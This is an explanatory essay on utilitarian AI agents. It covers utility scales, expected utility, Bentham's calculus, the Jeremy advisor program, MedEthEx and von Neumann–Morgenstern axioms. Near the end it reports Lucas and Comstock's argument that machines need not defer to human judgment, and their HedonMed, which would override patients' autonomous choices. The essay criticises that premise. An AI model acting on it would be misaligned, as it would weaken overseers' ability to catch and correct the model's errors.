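# Utilitarian decision-making for AI agents: measuring utility, comparing people and choosing under uncertainty

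## What a utilitarian calculation needs

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act (or the right rule) is the one that yields the greatest total good, counting everyone equally. Its classic proponents, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, developed it in Britain from the 1780s onwards. It later spread to economics, where many writers measure how well a society is doing by the sum of its members' utilities. It also spread to computer science, where programmers often give a machine a numerical score for outcomes and have it choose the act that scores best. A utilitarian AI agent is a machine of this kind whose score is the total good of everyone its acts affect.

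A rescue robot has enough battery for one trip across a flooded town. Five people are on a flat roof on the east side. They face a cold night but will almost certainly be alive when a boat arrives in the morning. Two people on the west side are in a house that is filling with water. The robot can bring back either group, and its designers want it to do the most good it can.

The robot needs a number for how much each person gains from a rescue, because the two people in the house stand to lose far more than the five on the roof. Suppose the designers settle on 10 for each person on the roof and 60 for each person in the house. The trip east is then worth 50 and the trip west is worth 120, so the robot should go west, even though it would rescue more people by going east.

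That sum works only if a point is worth the same on both sides of town. If the 60s came from a different questionnaire, whose points are worth only a third as much, then the trip west is worth 40 and the robot should go east. So far the designers have also ignored the road. If the robot has only a 40 per cent chance of reaching the house, it needs a rule for comparing a 40 per cent chance of 120 with a certain 50. Adding up the good therefore requires a number for each person, a common scale and a treatment of chance, and a change in any of them can reverse the answer.

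### Judging acts and judging rules

An act can make most people happier and still fail to maximise the good, if the few lose much more than the many gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* therefore warns against the common summary of utilitarianism as "the greatest happiness for the greatest number". The robot would make this mistake if it only counted how many people each act made happier.

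The entry breaks the classic view into eleven separate claims, and someone could consistently accept some and reject others. Four of them specify how to do the calculation. First, rightness depends on which consequences are best, so merely good ones are not enough. Second, the best consequences are those with the greatest total of good minus bad. Third, the total includes all people and any other sentient beings. Fourth, a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to anyone else, so the worst-off get no extra weight.

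Some utilitarians prefer average utility to total utility. If the number of people is fixed, both measures rank outcomes the same way. The rankings can differ when an act changes how many people there will be, as when a government decides whether to provide free contraceptives, because a larger population may have a higher total and a lower average.

For act utilitarians, an act is right if and only if it produces more net good than any other act open to the agent on that occasion. Rule utilitarians evaluate rules first. On a common version of their view, an act is wrong if it breaks a rule whose general acceptance would have better consequences than the acceptance of any incompatible rule. Rule utilitarians judge those rules by utility alone; *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* contrasts them with philosophers who also consider how equally a rule distributes utility.

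The standard example is a surgeon with five patients who will each die without a transplant, and a sixth, healthy patient whose organs would save them all. If the surgeon can be confident that nobody will find out, it seems an act utilitarian should favour killing the healthy patient. A rule utilitarian asks what would happen if people accepted a rule that let surgeons do this. Surgeons would misjudge some cases, patients would stay away from hospitals, and total utility would probably fall, so the rule utilitarian forbids the killing.

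Neither version requires anyone to calculate before acting. Most utilitarians use total good as the criterion for whether an act is right, but leave open how people should decide what to do. Bentham did not expect anyone to run his calculation before every moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but golfers don't calculate the forces. People who calculate often make mistakes, and may do more good by following ordinary rules. But if a programmer builds an AI agent to maximise total good, the criterion becomes the agent's decision procedure, and any error in the numbers directly affects its choices.

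### What the number might measure

The robot's 10s and 60s stood for how much each person gains, but philosophers disagree about what a gain consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts their answers into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. Bentham's list of what to measure in a pleasure begins with its intensity and duration. Because duration counts without limit, a long enough stretch of very faint pleasure must outweigh a full human life. The encyclopedia's example is an oyster that lives as long as one likes, and many people say they would choose eighty human years over an oyster's life of any length. Mill replied that pleasures also differ in quality, as judged by people who know both kinds. Another objection uses Robert Nozick's experience machine,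 an imaginary device that would give a person any experiences she liked while she achieved nothing and met nobody. If pleasure were all that mattered, refusing to plug in would seem irrational.

On a desire theory, what is good for people is getting what they want or prefer. The theory can handle the experience machine, since someone who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one. Economists came to favour the theory because pleasure is hard to measure, whereas choices can be observed and seem to reveal preferences. But people sometimes want things because of false beliefs. Someone may prefer to drink what is in a glass because she thinks it is beer, when it is acid. Some desire theorists therefore count only the desires people would still have if they were fully informed. Working out what those desires are requires some of the guesswork that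 economists had hoped to avoid.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people in themselves, not only because they bring pleasure or satisfy desires. Critics find this elitist because it implies that something can be good for people who neither want it nor enjoy it. Programming the theory into an AI agent raises a further problem, because somebody has to write the list and decide how much each item counts.

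These differences would change the robot's figures. Suppose one of the two people in the flooded house is an old man who understands the danger but refuses to leave without his dog, which the robot cannot carry. A designer who measures preferences might score rescuing him below zero. A designer who measures pleasure has to estimate how the rest of the man's life would feel. A designer who works from a list would presumably put health near the top, but might also include the freedom to run one's own life, and would then have to weigh the two against each other.

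### Order, distance and chance

Whatever the numbers measure, it matters how much information they carry. Suppose we know only that Monday was the coldest of three days and Wednesday the warmest. We could label the days 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 100, because these numbers are ordinal, meaning that they give only the order. Numbers that also give the relative size of the gaps are cardinal. If a thermometer shows 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius on the three days, the two rises are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But the zero and the size of a degree are conventions, and we can't say that Tuesday was "twice as warm" as Monday, since 68 is not twice 50.

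An ordinal utility scale ranks outcomes for a person, and a cardinal one also shows how far apart they are. Multiplying every value on a cardinal scale by the same positive number and adding a constant doesn't change how the gaps between outcomes compare.

A calculation that involves chance needs cardinal utilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with an example. One option gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first looks better. But if the numbers are ordinal, they only rank the outcomes, so the 5 could be replaced with a 10, which would still be the highest of the four. The averages would then be 3 and 5, and the second option would look better even though the person ranks the outcomes the same way.

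Options of this sort are lotteries, in the technical sense of a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The usual way to score one is by its expected utility: multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results. The robot's trip west is a lottery with a 0.4 chance of saving two people and a 0.6 chance of saving nobody. Its expected utility is

0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 0 = 48,

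which falls just short of the certain 50 in the east. With anything above about a 42 per cent chance of getting through, the robot should go west.

The probabilities may be objective, as in a lottery, or they may be only the chooser's degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) makes this distinction and illustrates the second case with a cook who wonders whether to crack one more egg into an omelette when the egg may be rotten. A robot on an unfamiliar road also has only degrees of belief, with no objective probabilities to use.

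Utilitarians also disagree about whether rightness depends on what was likely or on what actually happens. If Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and the bus crashes in a freak accident, some conclude that she acted wrongly, though blamelessly, while others judge her act by the consequences she could have foreseen. The dispute matters less for an agent that has to choose beforehand, because it can base its choice only on likely consequences.

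None of this puts two people's utilities on one scale. Two holidaymakers could rank the same three destinations identically and accept the same gambles between them, while one would love the top choice and the other would merely find it the least bad. We can work out the conversion between two thermometers in unknown units by dipping both in ice water and then in boiling water, but there is no agreed equivalent for people. Utilitarians have proposed many methods of interpersonal comparison (judging that one person gains more, or is better off, than another), and all have drawn criticism.

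To compare totals for a fixed group of people, a utilitarian has to measure everyone's utility in the same unit, but not from the same zero. Adding 1,000 to one person's utility in every outcome raises the totals for both of the robot's trips by 1,000, so their ranking doesn't change. Multiplying that person's utilities by ten, however, may well reverse the ranking.

### Two meanings of "utility"

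So far "utility" has covered both how good an outcome is for someone and how strongly someone prefers it. These are different things, and using one word for both has caused much confusion.

*‘Utility’* (Broome, 1999) traces how the word's meaning has shifted. It first meant usefulness, and Bentham used it for an object's tendency to produce benefit or happiness. Economists adopted Bentham's definition but gradually changed it, until a person's utility meant her own good rather than her usefulness in producing good.

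They gave the word a second, technical meaning, which John Broome sets out in *Lessons from economics*. In this sense, utility is the value of a function that represents a person's preferences, so one thing has more utility than another if and only if she prefers it. She therefore maximises her utility by definition, whatever she wants. If a mother would give up her own health to protect her child's, that outcome has more utility in this sense, even if it is worse for her.

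Chance widens the gap between what a person prefers and what is good for her. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose choices between lotteries meet certain conditions can be given a cardinal utility scale on which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. That scale need not measure how well off she is. Broome gives the example of a person whose day is good in proportion to the hours she spends on deep problems in philosophy. She can have one hour for certain, or an even chance of two hours or none. Both options give the same expected amount of good, yet she may reasonably prefer the sure hour because risk to her good is bad for her. Her preference scale might then run 0 for no hours, 0.7 for one and 1 for two, so that the gamble scores 0.5. On that scale the first hour is worth more than twice as much as the second, although by assumption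 each adds the same amount to her good. Broome thinks that many economists missed this difference because they called both quantities "utility", and he would like philosophers to stop using the word for a person's good.

Few people have followed his advice, least of all in computing. Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, observe that computer scientists use utility as a proxy for individual goodness, and its sum as a measure of social welfare, often without considering alternatives. Later in the same paragraph, they describe utility as representing an agent's preferences over states of the world. Each usage is standard in its own field, but a reader who misses the switch could easily conclude that a machine does good by maximising its utility.

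### The sum inside an AI agent

Burton and colleagues define an AI as "any artificial, autonomous decision maker". Here, an AI agent is slightly more narrowly defined as a system that observes its situation, predicts what would follow from each available act, and selects the act with the highest numerical score. The score can be anything a programmer can specify, such as a chess program's chance of winning or the number of parcels a warehouse robot moves in an hour. Either machine could maximise its expected score perfectly without its calculation including anyone's good.

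The agent is utilitarian only if the score adds up the good of everyone affected. For an act *a*, with possible outcomes *o* and people numbered 1 to *n*, that score is

score(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × [u₁(*o*) + u₂(*o*) + … + uₙ(*o*)],

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, u₁(*o*) is the first person's utility in that outcome, and Σ adds up over all the outcomes. The agent works out this figure for each act and picks the largest.

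Every part of the formula needs something that mathematics alone cannot supply, so any theorem or machine said to carry out the calculation raises three questions. First, does each individual u measure a person's good or their preferences, and how does anyone find out its value? Second, what makes one person's u comparable with another's, so that the two can be added? Third, how does chance enter the calculation, and where do the probabilities P come from?

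## Bentham's calculus and Jeremy, a program that carried it out

In chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham explained how to work out whether an act does more good than harm. Later writers call his method the felicific calculus, from the Latin for "making happy". Bentham had legislators in mind. In his view, their aim is to bring about pleasure and prevent pain, and they also use pleasures and pains as tools, so they need to know how much each one is worth. More than two centuries later, three American researchers wrote a program called Jeremy that carries out a simplified version of the method.

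### Seven circumstances and six steps

For Bentham, the value to one person of a pleasure or pain taken by itself depends on its intensity, duration, certainty, and "propinquity or remoteness", meaning how soon it will come. Anyone judging an act should consider two more circumstances. Fecundity is the chance that a sensation will lead to others of the same kind, as when a child enjoys a swimming lesson and goes on to enjoy swimming for years. Purity is the chance that it won't lead to sensations of the opposite kind. The pleasure of heavy drinking is impure because a hangover is likely to follow. The seventh circumstance is extent, the number of people affected.

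The calculation has six steps. The first five cover one of the people whom the act affects most directly. Steps 1 and 2 list the value of each pleasure and each pain that the act produces at first, and steps 3 and 4 do the same for each later pleasure and each later pain. Step 5 subtracts the pains from the pleasures to get that person's balance. Step 6 repeats the process for everyone else affected and sets the total of the good balances against the total of the bad ones.

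Suppose Clara is thinking of holding a loud party for ten guests, and the noise will keep three neighbours awake. She might fill in the steps like this:

| | One guest | One neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| First pleasures | 8 (the party) | 0 |
| First pains | −1 (the taxi fare) | −5 (lost sleep) |
| Later pleasures | 3 (a new friend) | 0 |
| Later pains | −4 (a hangover) | −2 (a tired day at work) |
| Balance | 6 | −7 |

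Ten guests at 6 and three neighbours at −7 give 60 − 21 = 39, so the party does more good than harm. But a quieter party might score 45, so Clara has to repeat the calculation for each possible act to find the right one.

The table already includes three of the seven circumstances. Fecundity and purity appear as the later pleasures and pains, and extent as the number of people. Bentham points out that fecundity and purity are strictly properties of the act, not of the pleasure itself. A programmer who multiplied all seven circumstances together would therefore count the hangover twice. The other four circumstances have to determine each entry, but the chapter doesn't explain how to turn them into a number like 8.

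Bentham did not insist on the full calculation every time, but he wanted people to keep it in mind because their reasoning would be more exact the closer it came to that calculation.

### Did Bentham leave out probability?

Burton and colleagues write that classic utilitarianism "does not associate probabilities on possible outcomes" and therefore differs from the planning methods used in AI. They add that expected utility fits well into a utilitarian framework. The claim about probabilities is mostly wrong about Bentham. Certainty is third on his list, and he defines both fecundity and purity as chances. He also gives the example of an estate, which he says everyone agrees is worth less to a man who may never possess it.

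Bentham attaches certainty to each separate pleasure and pain, whereas the modern formula for a utilitarian agent attaches a probability to each complete outcome. The two methods always agree if the total is just the sum of the parts and the agent multiplies each part by its probability. Suppose two of Clara's guests depend on the same train, which has an even chance of running, and each would gain 6 from the party. Working by outcomes, she gets 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6. Working person by person, she gets 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.

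But Bentham doesn't say in this chapter that she should multiply. He says only that the value of a pleasure will be "greater or less" according to its certainty. He doesn't say by how much, so many rules fit his description. Suppose a pleasure worth 10 has an even chance of happening. Multiplying by the probability gives 5, so Clara should prefer this pleasure to a certain 4. Multiplying by the square of the probability gives 2.5, so she should prefer the certain 4. The first rule was already available, since mathematicians had been multiplying prizes by probabilities to value gambles since the seventeenth century. Much later, von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a justification for applying it to a person's utilities.

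Bentham's other difficulty was that he had no unit of intensity. The rule he borrowed from the mathematicians could not supply one, because it needs cardinal figures to work on. He seems to have known this was a problem. He writes that buyers of land never think about the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because that depends on how each owner will use it. *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013), an article that draws on his manuscripts, quotes a note in which he says that money divides into parts that people can count, but "pleasure or pain itself is not" divisible in that way.

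He also had trouble trading intensity against duration. In an essay on lotteries, he compares the long, mild pleasure of hoping to win with the sharp, brief regret of drawing a blank. He admits that it is hard to equate a feeling whose value is mostly intensity with one whose value is mostly duration, but says he cannot believe the regret outweighs the hope, even for the most melancholy people. He may well be right, but he judges the two feelings as wholes and doesn't calculate the result.

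Bentham often used money when he needed an actual figure. To compare a fine with a prison term, he used the offender's average daily earnings as the exchange rate. In another manuscript, he argued that money could measure even a pleasure that money had not caused. Money gives the legislator a unit he can count, but the same sum means different things to different people. Bentham himself insisted that punishment varies in a similar way, since the same sentence on paper is not the same punishment in reality for people who differ in fortune, sex or condition.

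When Bentham wrote about civil law, however, he told his readers to set aside everything about individuals except their wealth. He said that people's particular sensibilities were impossible to know, and that nobody could form any general proposition without this simplification. So he made people comparable by deciding to treat them as alike. That policy is reasonable for a legislator writing one law for millions of strangers, but weaker for a doctor or a robot dealing with two particular people.

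### Actual and expected consequences

People who agree to multiply by probabilities can still disagree about whether an act's likely or actual consequences make it right. Bentham can be read either way. He wrote that disputes about utility depend on "the probability of certain future contingencies", but he also measured how harmful an act's tendency was by the sum of its consequences. *Bentham on Mensuration* takes him to mean predicted consequences in both passages.

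Later utilitarians disagreed about whether to judge an act by its actual or its expected consequences. In the early twentieth century, G. E. Moore judged acts by their actual consequences. On his view, Alice was wrong to buy the runaway's bus ticket. J. J. C. Smart proposed calling an act "right" if it in fact has the best results and "rational" if it was likely to have them on the evidence the person had. Others use "right" for the act with the best expected consequences, and by that definition Alice acted rightly.

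Moore's side can point to how people judge their past choices. Someone who learns that her advice led to a disaster will often say that she was wrong, and mean more than that she was unlucky. But an act's effects go on for years, perhaps centuries, and if they all count, nobody ever knows whether an act was right. A standard that no one can apply when choosing also gives little guidance. In some cases, the sensible choice is even an act that is certain not to turn out best.

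Anyone who judges actions by their expected consequences has to say whose expectations count. Suppose a doctor relies on a misprinted leaflet and gives her patient a drug that rarely works. She acted rightly according to her own beliefs, but perhaps not according to the evidence she could have looked up.

Engineers face a version of this dispute when they test a machine. If they grade it only by how its choices turned out, luck can put a program that takes bad gambles ahead of one that takes good gambles, at least until they have seen many cases. If they grade it by expected consequences, they need probabilities that don't come from the program itself, because otherwise a program with foolish beliefs would get full marks for acting on them.

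### What Jeremy calculates

Two computer scientists, Michael Anderson and Chris Armen, and a philosopher, Susan Leigh Anderson, built Jeremy to find out whether a machine could follow an ethical theory. They began with hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that most clearly offered a way to make ethics computable. Their version judges an act by the net pleasure it is expected to produce.

Jeremy is an advisor, so it does nothing by itself. As Anderson, Anderson and Armen explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), the user types in a description of an act and the name of a person it affects, and then picks two labels from short lists. One says how pleasant or unpleasant the act would be for that person, and the other says how likely this is. The user repeats the process for every person and every act under consideration. The program turns the labels into numbers:

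| Pleasure or displeasure | Score | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very pleasurable | 2 | Very likely | 0.8 |
| Somewhat pleasurable | 1 | Somewhat likely | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | Not very likely | 0.2 |
| Somewhat displeasurable | −1 | | |
| Very displeasurable | −2 | | |

For each person it multiplies the two scores, and it then adds up the products for each act:

net pleasure of an act = Σ (pleasure score × likelihood score), summed over the people affected.

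The act with the highest total is the right one. If two acts tie for the highest total, Jeremy displays both, because they are equally right under the theory.

Suppose act X would give one person something very pleasurable but is not very likely to succeed, while act Y would very likely give her something somewhat pleasurable. If we ignore the probabilities, X scores 2 and Y scores 1. Jeremy multiplies each score by its probability, a step that chapter IV left out, so X scores 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and Y scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. Jeremy therefore recommends Y.

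Jeremy does not ask how long a pleasure will last. A year of severe pain and an hour of severe toothache both score −2, or −1.6 if they are very likely. The obvious repair is to multiply by duration as well, so that

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability).

If duration is measured in days, the year of pain scores −2 × 365 × 0.8 = −584 and the hour of toothache scores about −0.07. The repair also brings back the objection about the long-lived oyster.

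### Where the numbers come from

Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal version of such a program might follow the theory better than people do, provided it has the same data a person would need. It would do the arithmetic strictly where people estimate, it would be impartial, and it could consider every possible act. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes the stronger claim that a machine's computation of utility is more reliable than human moral arithmetic could ever be. But Jeremy's arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. The hard part is choosing the labels, which Jeremy leaves entirely to the user. She also decides which acts to consider and who is affected. If she leaves out the neighbours, the program won't count them, however impartially it treats the people on her list.

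Even a careful user can only choose among five levels of pleasure, and the program sets how far apart they are. In the example above, Y won because Jeremy scores "very pleasurable" at twice the value of "somewhat pleasurable". If the ratio were more than four, X would win. The labels are ordinal, and the user has no way to enter whether the right ratio for her is two or five.

The likelihood scale has a similar weakness at the bottom. A medicine might have a very unpleasant side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. The user would presumably enter "not very likely", and Jeremy would score the risk as −2 × 0.2 = −0.4. The true probability would give −0.002, so the program overstates the risk by a factor of 200. Small chances of serious harm are common in medicine, so this error could easily lead the program to reject a good treatment.

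These faults would be there if Jeremy only ever advised people about themselves. Adding up different people's scores requires a further assumption, that one person's "very pleasurable" is worth the same as another's. Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing a holiday:

| | Mountains | Seaside |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | very pleasurable, very likely: 1.6 | neither: 0 |
| Ben | somewhat displeasurable, very likely: −0.8 | very pleasurable, somewhat likely: 1.0 |
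| Total | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Jeremy chooses the seaside for them. But perhaps Ben's "very" for the seaside describes the same amount of pleasure that Ann would call "somewhat". His 1.0 should then be 0.5, and they should go to the mountains. The program has no way to detect this, and asking Ben to think harder about his answer wouldn't help, because he is using the word correctly as he understands it. Bentham had a reason for treating people as alike, since he was making rules for people he would never meet. Jeremy is given the names of the people it advises but still can't adjust for differences between them.

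### Why its builders moved on

The builders gave up the theory for a different reason. They had set four tests for a theory that tells people how to act: it should never contradict itself, give an answer in every dilemma, be possible for people to follow, and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. In their view, hedonistic act utilitarianism passes the first three but fails the fourth because it could permit killing one person to save five, as in the transplant case. *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) adds that the theory ignores what people deserve for their past behaviour, since it counts only future consequences.

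The Andersons continued to believe that ethics is computable. A machine that has to act needs exact instructions, so trying to write them forces philosophers to be clearer about what their theories require. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons' article in Philosophy Now, quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "AI makes Philosophy honest." In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson still holds that ethics is computable in principle, though she doubts that all thought is, and gives artistic ideas as a possible exception. Jeremy supports her claim only in part. It shows that a computer can find the act the theory recommends when given the figures, but it doesn't show that a computer could produce the figures, because it gets them from the user.

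Their next systems followed W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century philosopher who thought that people have several basic duties, including keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm. Each duty is prima facie, which means that a stronger duty can override it in a particular case. Ross offered only intuition for deciding which duty is stronger when two conflict. The researchers therefore collected cases on which ethicists agree and had a program learn a general principle from them.

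Anderson and colleagues tried this with MedEthEx, a system for cases in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The system considers three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. An expert scores how far each option satisfies or violates each duty, on a scale from −2 to 2. They report that the program needed only four of the 18 possible cases, plus their mirror images, to learn a principle that covered the rest.

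In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The ethicists would accept his decision. The program learned a principle that gives the same answer. Under it, the health worker should challenge a refusal only if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would also do some harm or forgo a large benefit. So no amount of harm to the patient can justify challenging a fully autonomous decision, whereas in a utilitarian sum a large enough loss of pleasure will always outweigh the other considerations.

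MedEthEx still needs an expert to judge whether a violation is a −1 or a −2, much as Jeremy's user had to choose between "somewhat" and "very". But it handles one patient at a time, so it doesn't have to compare one person's −2 with another's.

### Hedonism again

Other researchers continued to build on hedonism. The AAAI (2005), the main American association for AI research, held a symposium on machine ethics whose programme included the Andersons' work with Armen and a plan for the Utilibot, a mobile robot based on utilitarianism. *AI safety engineering through introduction of self-reference into felicific calculus*, by Majot and Yampolskiy, suggests giving an AI agent Bentham's calculus together with synthetic pain, pleasure and empathy to make the calculation easier. It is hard to see how this would supply the missing unit, because the machine's artificial pain would be a number that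 its designers chose and would still have to match to what people feel.

The most developed reply to the Andersons is *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* (2015), by the philosophers Joshua Lucas and Gary Comstock. They argue that human beings have one overriding duty, to "satisfice expected welfare", and that artificial agents share it because they have the same duties as human beings. To satisfice is to choose an option that is good enough, without necessarily finding the best. This suits an agent with limited time to gather information and calculate.

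Lucas and Comstock's imagined machine, HedonMed, looks after patients. It calculates how each option would affect everyone's happiness and treats autonomy as one important ingredient of happiness. On rare occasions it would overrule a patient's fully autonomous decision for the sake of welfare, which the Andersons' machine would never do. If HedonMed can't finish its calculation in time, it follows ordinary moral rules, such as that patients should take the medicine their doctor prescribes, until the calculation is ready. Lucas and Comstock take this arrangement from R. M. Hare, a utilitarian who thought that people should live by simple rules most of the time and calculate only when they have the time and information to do it well.

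The Andersons praised Ross's theory because it allows for "needed exceptions" to any single principle. Lucas and Comstock reply that this begs the question, since an exception is needed only if the intuition behind it is correct, and a utilitarian who has calculated carefully may conclude that it isn't. This is a fair point against using agreement with experts as a final test. It weakens the Andersons' practical case less, because HedonMed would also start from figures that experts supply, and Lucas and Comstock accept that doctors will stop using it if its advice differs too much from theirs.

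Their argument is weak at its second premise. They consider the objection that machines might have an extra duty to defer to human judgment, and reject it because human judgment is prone to prejudice and bias. But a utilitarian could want a machine to defer even to fallible people if they sometimes catch errors in its figures that it would miss. The premise needs an argument that machines do better without this check, and human bias alone doesn't show that they do.

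It is also unclear how much HedonMed would satisfice. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* counts a decision as adequate if it makes some people happier overall without causing anyone unhappiness. Yet the paper also approves of leaving Paul in tolerable pain so that Peter can have the medicine that will save his life, and Paul is surely less happy as a result. That answer is plausible, but it comes from comparing Paul's loss with Peter's gain. The paper ends by giving machines the duty "to produce the greatest good", which is the maximising view that satisficing was supposed to replace.

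Lucas and Comstock defend such numbers by pointing out that doctors ask patients to rate their pain from 1 to 10. Patients find the question awkward but can usually answer it. These ratings are useful for following one patient over time. If Paul goes from 7 to 4 after a dose, the dose has probably helped. The ratings are much less useful for deciding who should get the last dose when Paul and Peter both say 6.

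## Von Neumann and Morgenstern: measuring one person's utility with gambles

Pain ratings depend on how people describe their own feelings. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used people's choices instead. In a book first published in 1944, they showed how to measure the strength of someone's preference for an outcome by the risks she would take to get it. In this section, "utility" means strength of preference measured this way.

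### Bernoulli's lottery ticket

In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published a paper on gambling, which was translated into English in 1954 as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. He imagines a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an equal chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing. On average the ticket pays 10,000 ducats. Yet Bernoulli thinks the poor man would be wise to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would be unwise to refuse to buy it at that price. Both choices can be right if the value of a ducat depends on how many ducats its owner already has.

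Bernoulli supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to a person's existing wealth, so an extra ducat is worth about half as much to someone with 200 ducats as to someone with 100. Adding up these small gains gives a logarithmic curve,

u(x) = b × log(x/a),

where x is the person's wealth after the gamble, a is her wealth before it and b is any positive constant. Suppose a man with 100 ducats bets 50 of them on a fair coin. He will end up with either 50 or 150, which still averages 100. But the bet has the same expected utility as having √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, for certain. By his own lights he has thrown away 13 ducats.

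The curve also explains why insurance can benefit both sides. In another of Bernoulli's examples, a merchant ships a cargo worth 10,000 rubles on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles, although the average loss is 500. Bernoulli calculates that the merchant should buy it if his other wealth is less than about 5,043 rubles, and that an insurer with more than about 14,243 rubles should be willing to sell it.

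Bernoulli had little evidence that the curve was a logarithm. He admitted exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer had already suggested the square root of wealth, which gives a curve of a similar shape. Someone would have had to measure utility to choose between the two curves.

By the early twentieth century, some economists doubted that anyone could measure utility, because a man who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk reveals only the order of his preferences (an ordinal scale). Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Preference* credits the philosopher Frank Ramsey with solving this problem in 1926, when he noticed that people's choices under uncertainty reveal more than the order. Von Neumann later rediscovered the idea.

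Suppose we offer the tea drinker either a cup of coffee or a cup that will contain tea or milk, depending on a coin toss. If he takes the coffee, von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, would conclude that he prefers coffee to milk by more than he prefers tea to coffee, without asking him how much he likes each drink.

### The four axioms

This method works only if a person's choices meet certain conditions, called axioms. The usual modern version has four. Here A, B and C are outcomes or lotteries. A ≽ B means she likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B means she likes them equally. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives her A with probability p and C otherwise.

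| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two options. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | Her comparisons never run in a circle. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then B ~ pA + (1 − p)C for some p from 0 to 1 |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which she prefers. | For any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C |

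Maurice, a traveller in Schwarz's chapter, seems to break transitivity. He would choose Rome over the mountains because the mountains frighten him, and home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the mountains over home, because staying at home would be cowardly.

Continuity fails if some outcome is infinitely good or bad. If eternal life were infinitely valuable, even a tiny chance of it would beat every ordinary outcome, so no gamble on it could be exactly as good as a pleasant afternoon.

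To see the appeal of independence, suppose a friend will toss a coin and take you out if it lands heads. If it lands tails, you will both stay at home. She asks whether you would like the cinema or the theatre. What happens on tails is the same whichever you choose, so it seems irrelevant to your answer.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list was slightly different and had no axiom called independence. They explicitly assumed that people care only about the final probabilities, not about whether a gamble takes place in one stage or two. The modern list often leaves this assumption implicit.

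### The theorem and how to build the scale

If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a utility function u such that, for any two lotteries, she prefers the one with the higher expected utility. Conversely, anyone who always chooses by expected utility satisfies the axioms. The same is true of a company, a robot or a language model, as long as it has preferences between lotteries.

The proof shows how to find the numbers. Suppose Dora has a bad knee. At best she will run again, and at worst she will always need a stick. In between, she might walk comfortably or with some pain. We give running a utility of 1 and always needing a stick a utility of 0.

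We then ask her to choose between walking comfortably for certain and an operation that will let her run with probability p but otherwise leave her walking with a stick. This is a standard gamble. If p is 0.99 she takes the operation, and if p is 0.1 she refuses it. Continuity implies that there is a probability at which she has no preference, and independence implies that there is only one, because a higher chance of the best outcome is always better. Suppose it is 0.7. The operation then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so walking comfortably must also have a utility of 0.7. A second standard gamble might give walking with some pain a utility of 0.4.

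Now suppose that physiotherapy offers Dora an equal chance of walking comfortably or with some pain. She likes walking comfortably exactly as much as an operation with a 0.7 chance of success, so by independence we can substitute that operation without making the physiotherapy better or worse for her. We can do the same for walking with pain, using an operation with a 0.4 chance. After both substitutions, physiotherapy has become a two-stage gamble that ends with Dora either running or using a stick. Her chance of running is

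0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55.

So Dora is indifferent between physiotherapy and an operation with a 55 per cent chance of success, and the physiotherapy's expected utility is 0.55. We can convert any other lottery over these outcomes into an equivalent operation in the same way. Dora will prefer the lottery whose equivalent operation gives her the higher chance of running, which is the one with the higher expected utility.

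Bentham's calculus gave no justification for multiplying by the probability rather than, say, by its square. Measuring utility with gambles provides one, because Dora's utilities are themselves probabilities of getting the best outcome and so combine as probabilities do.

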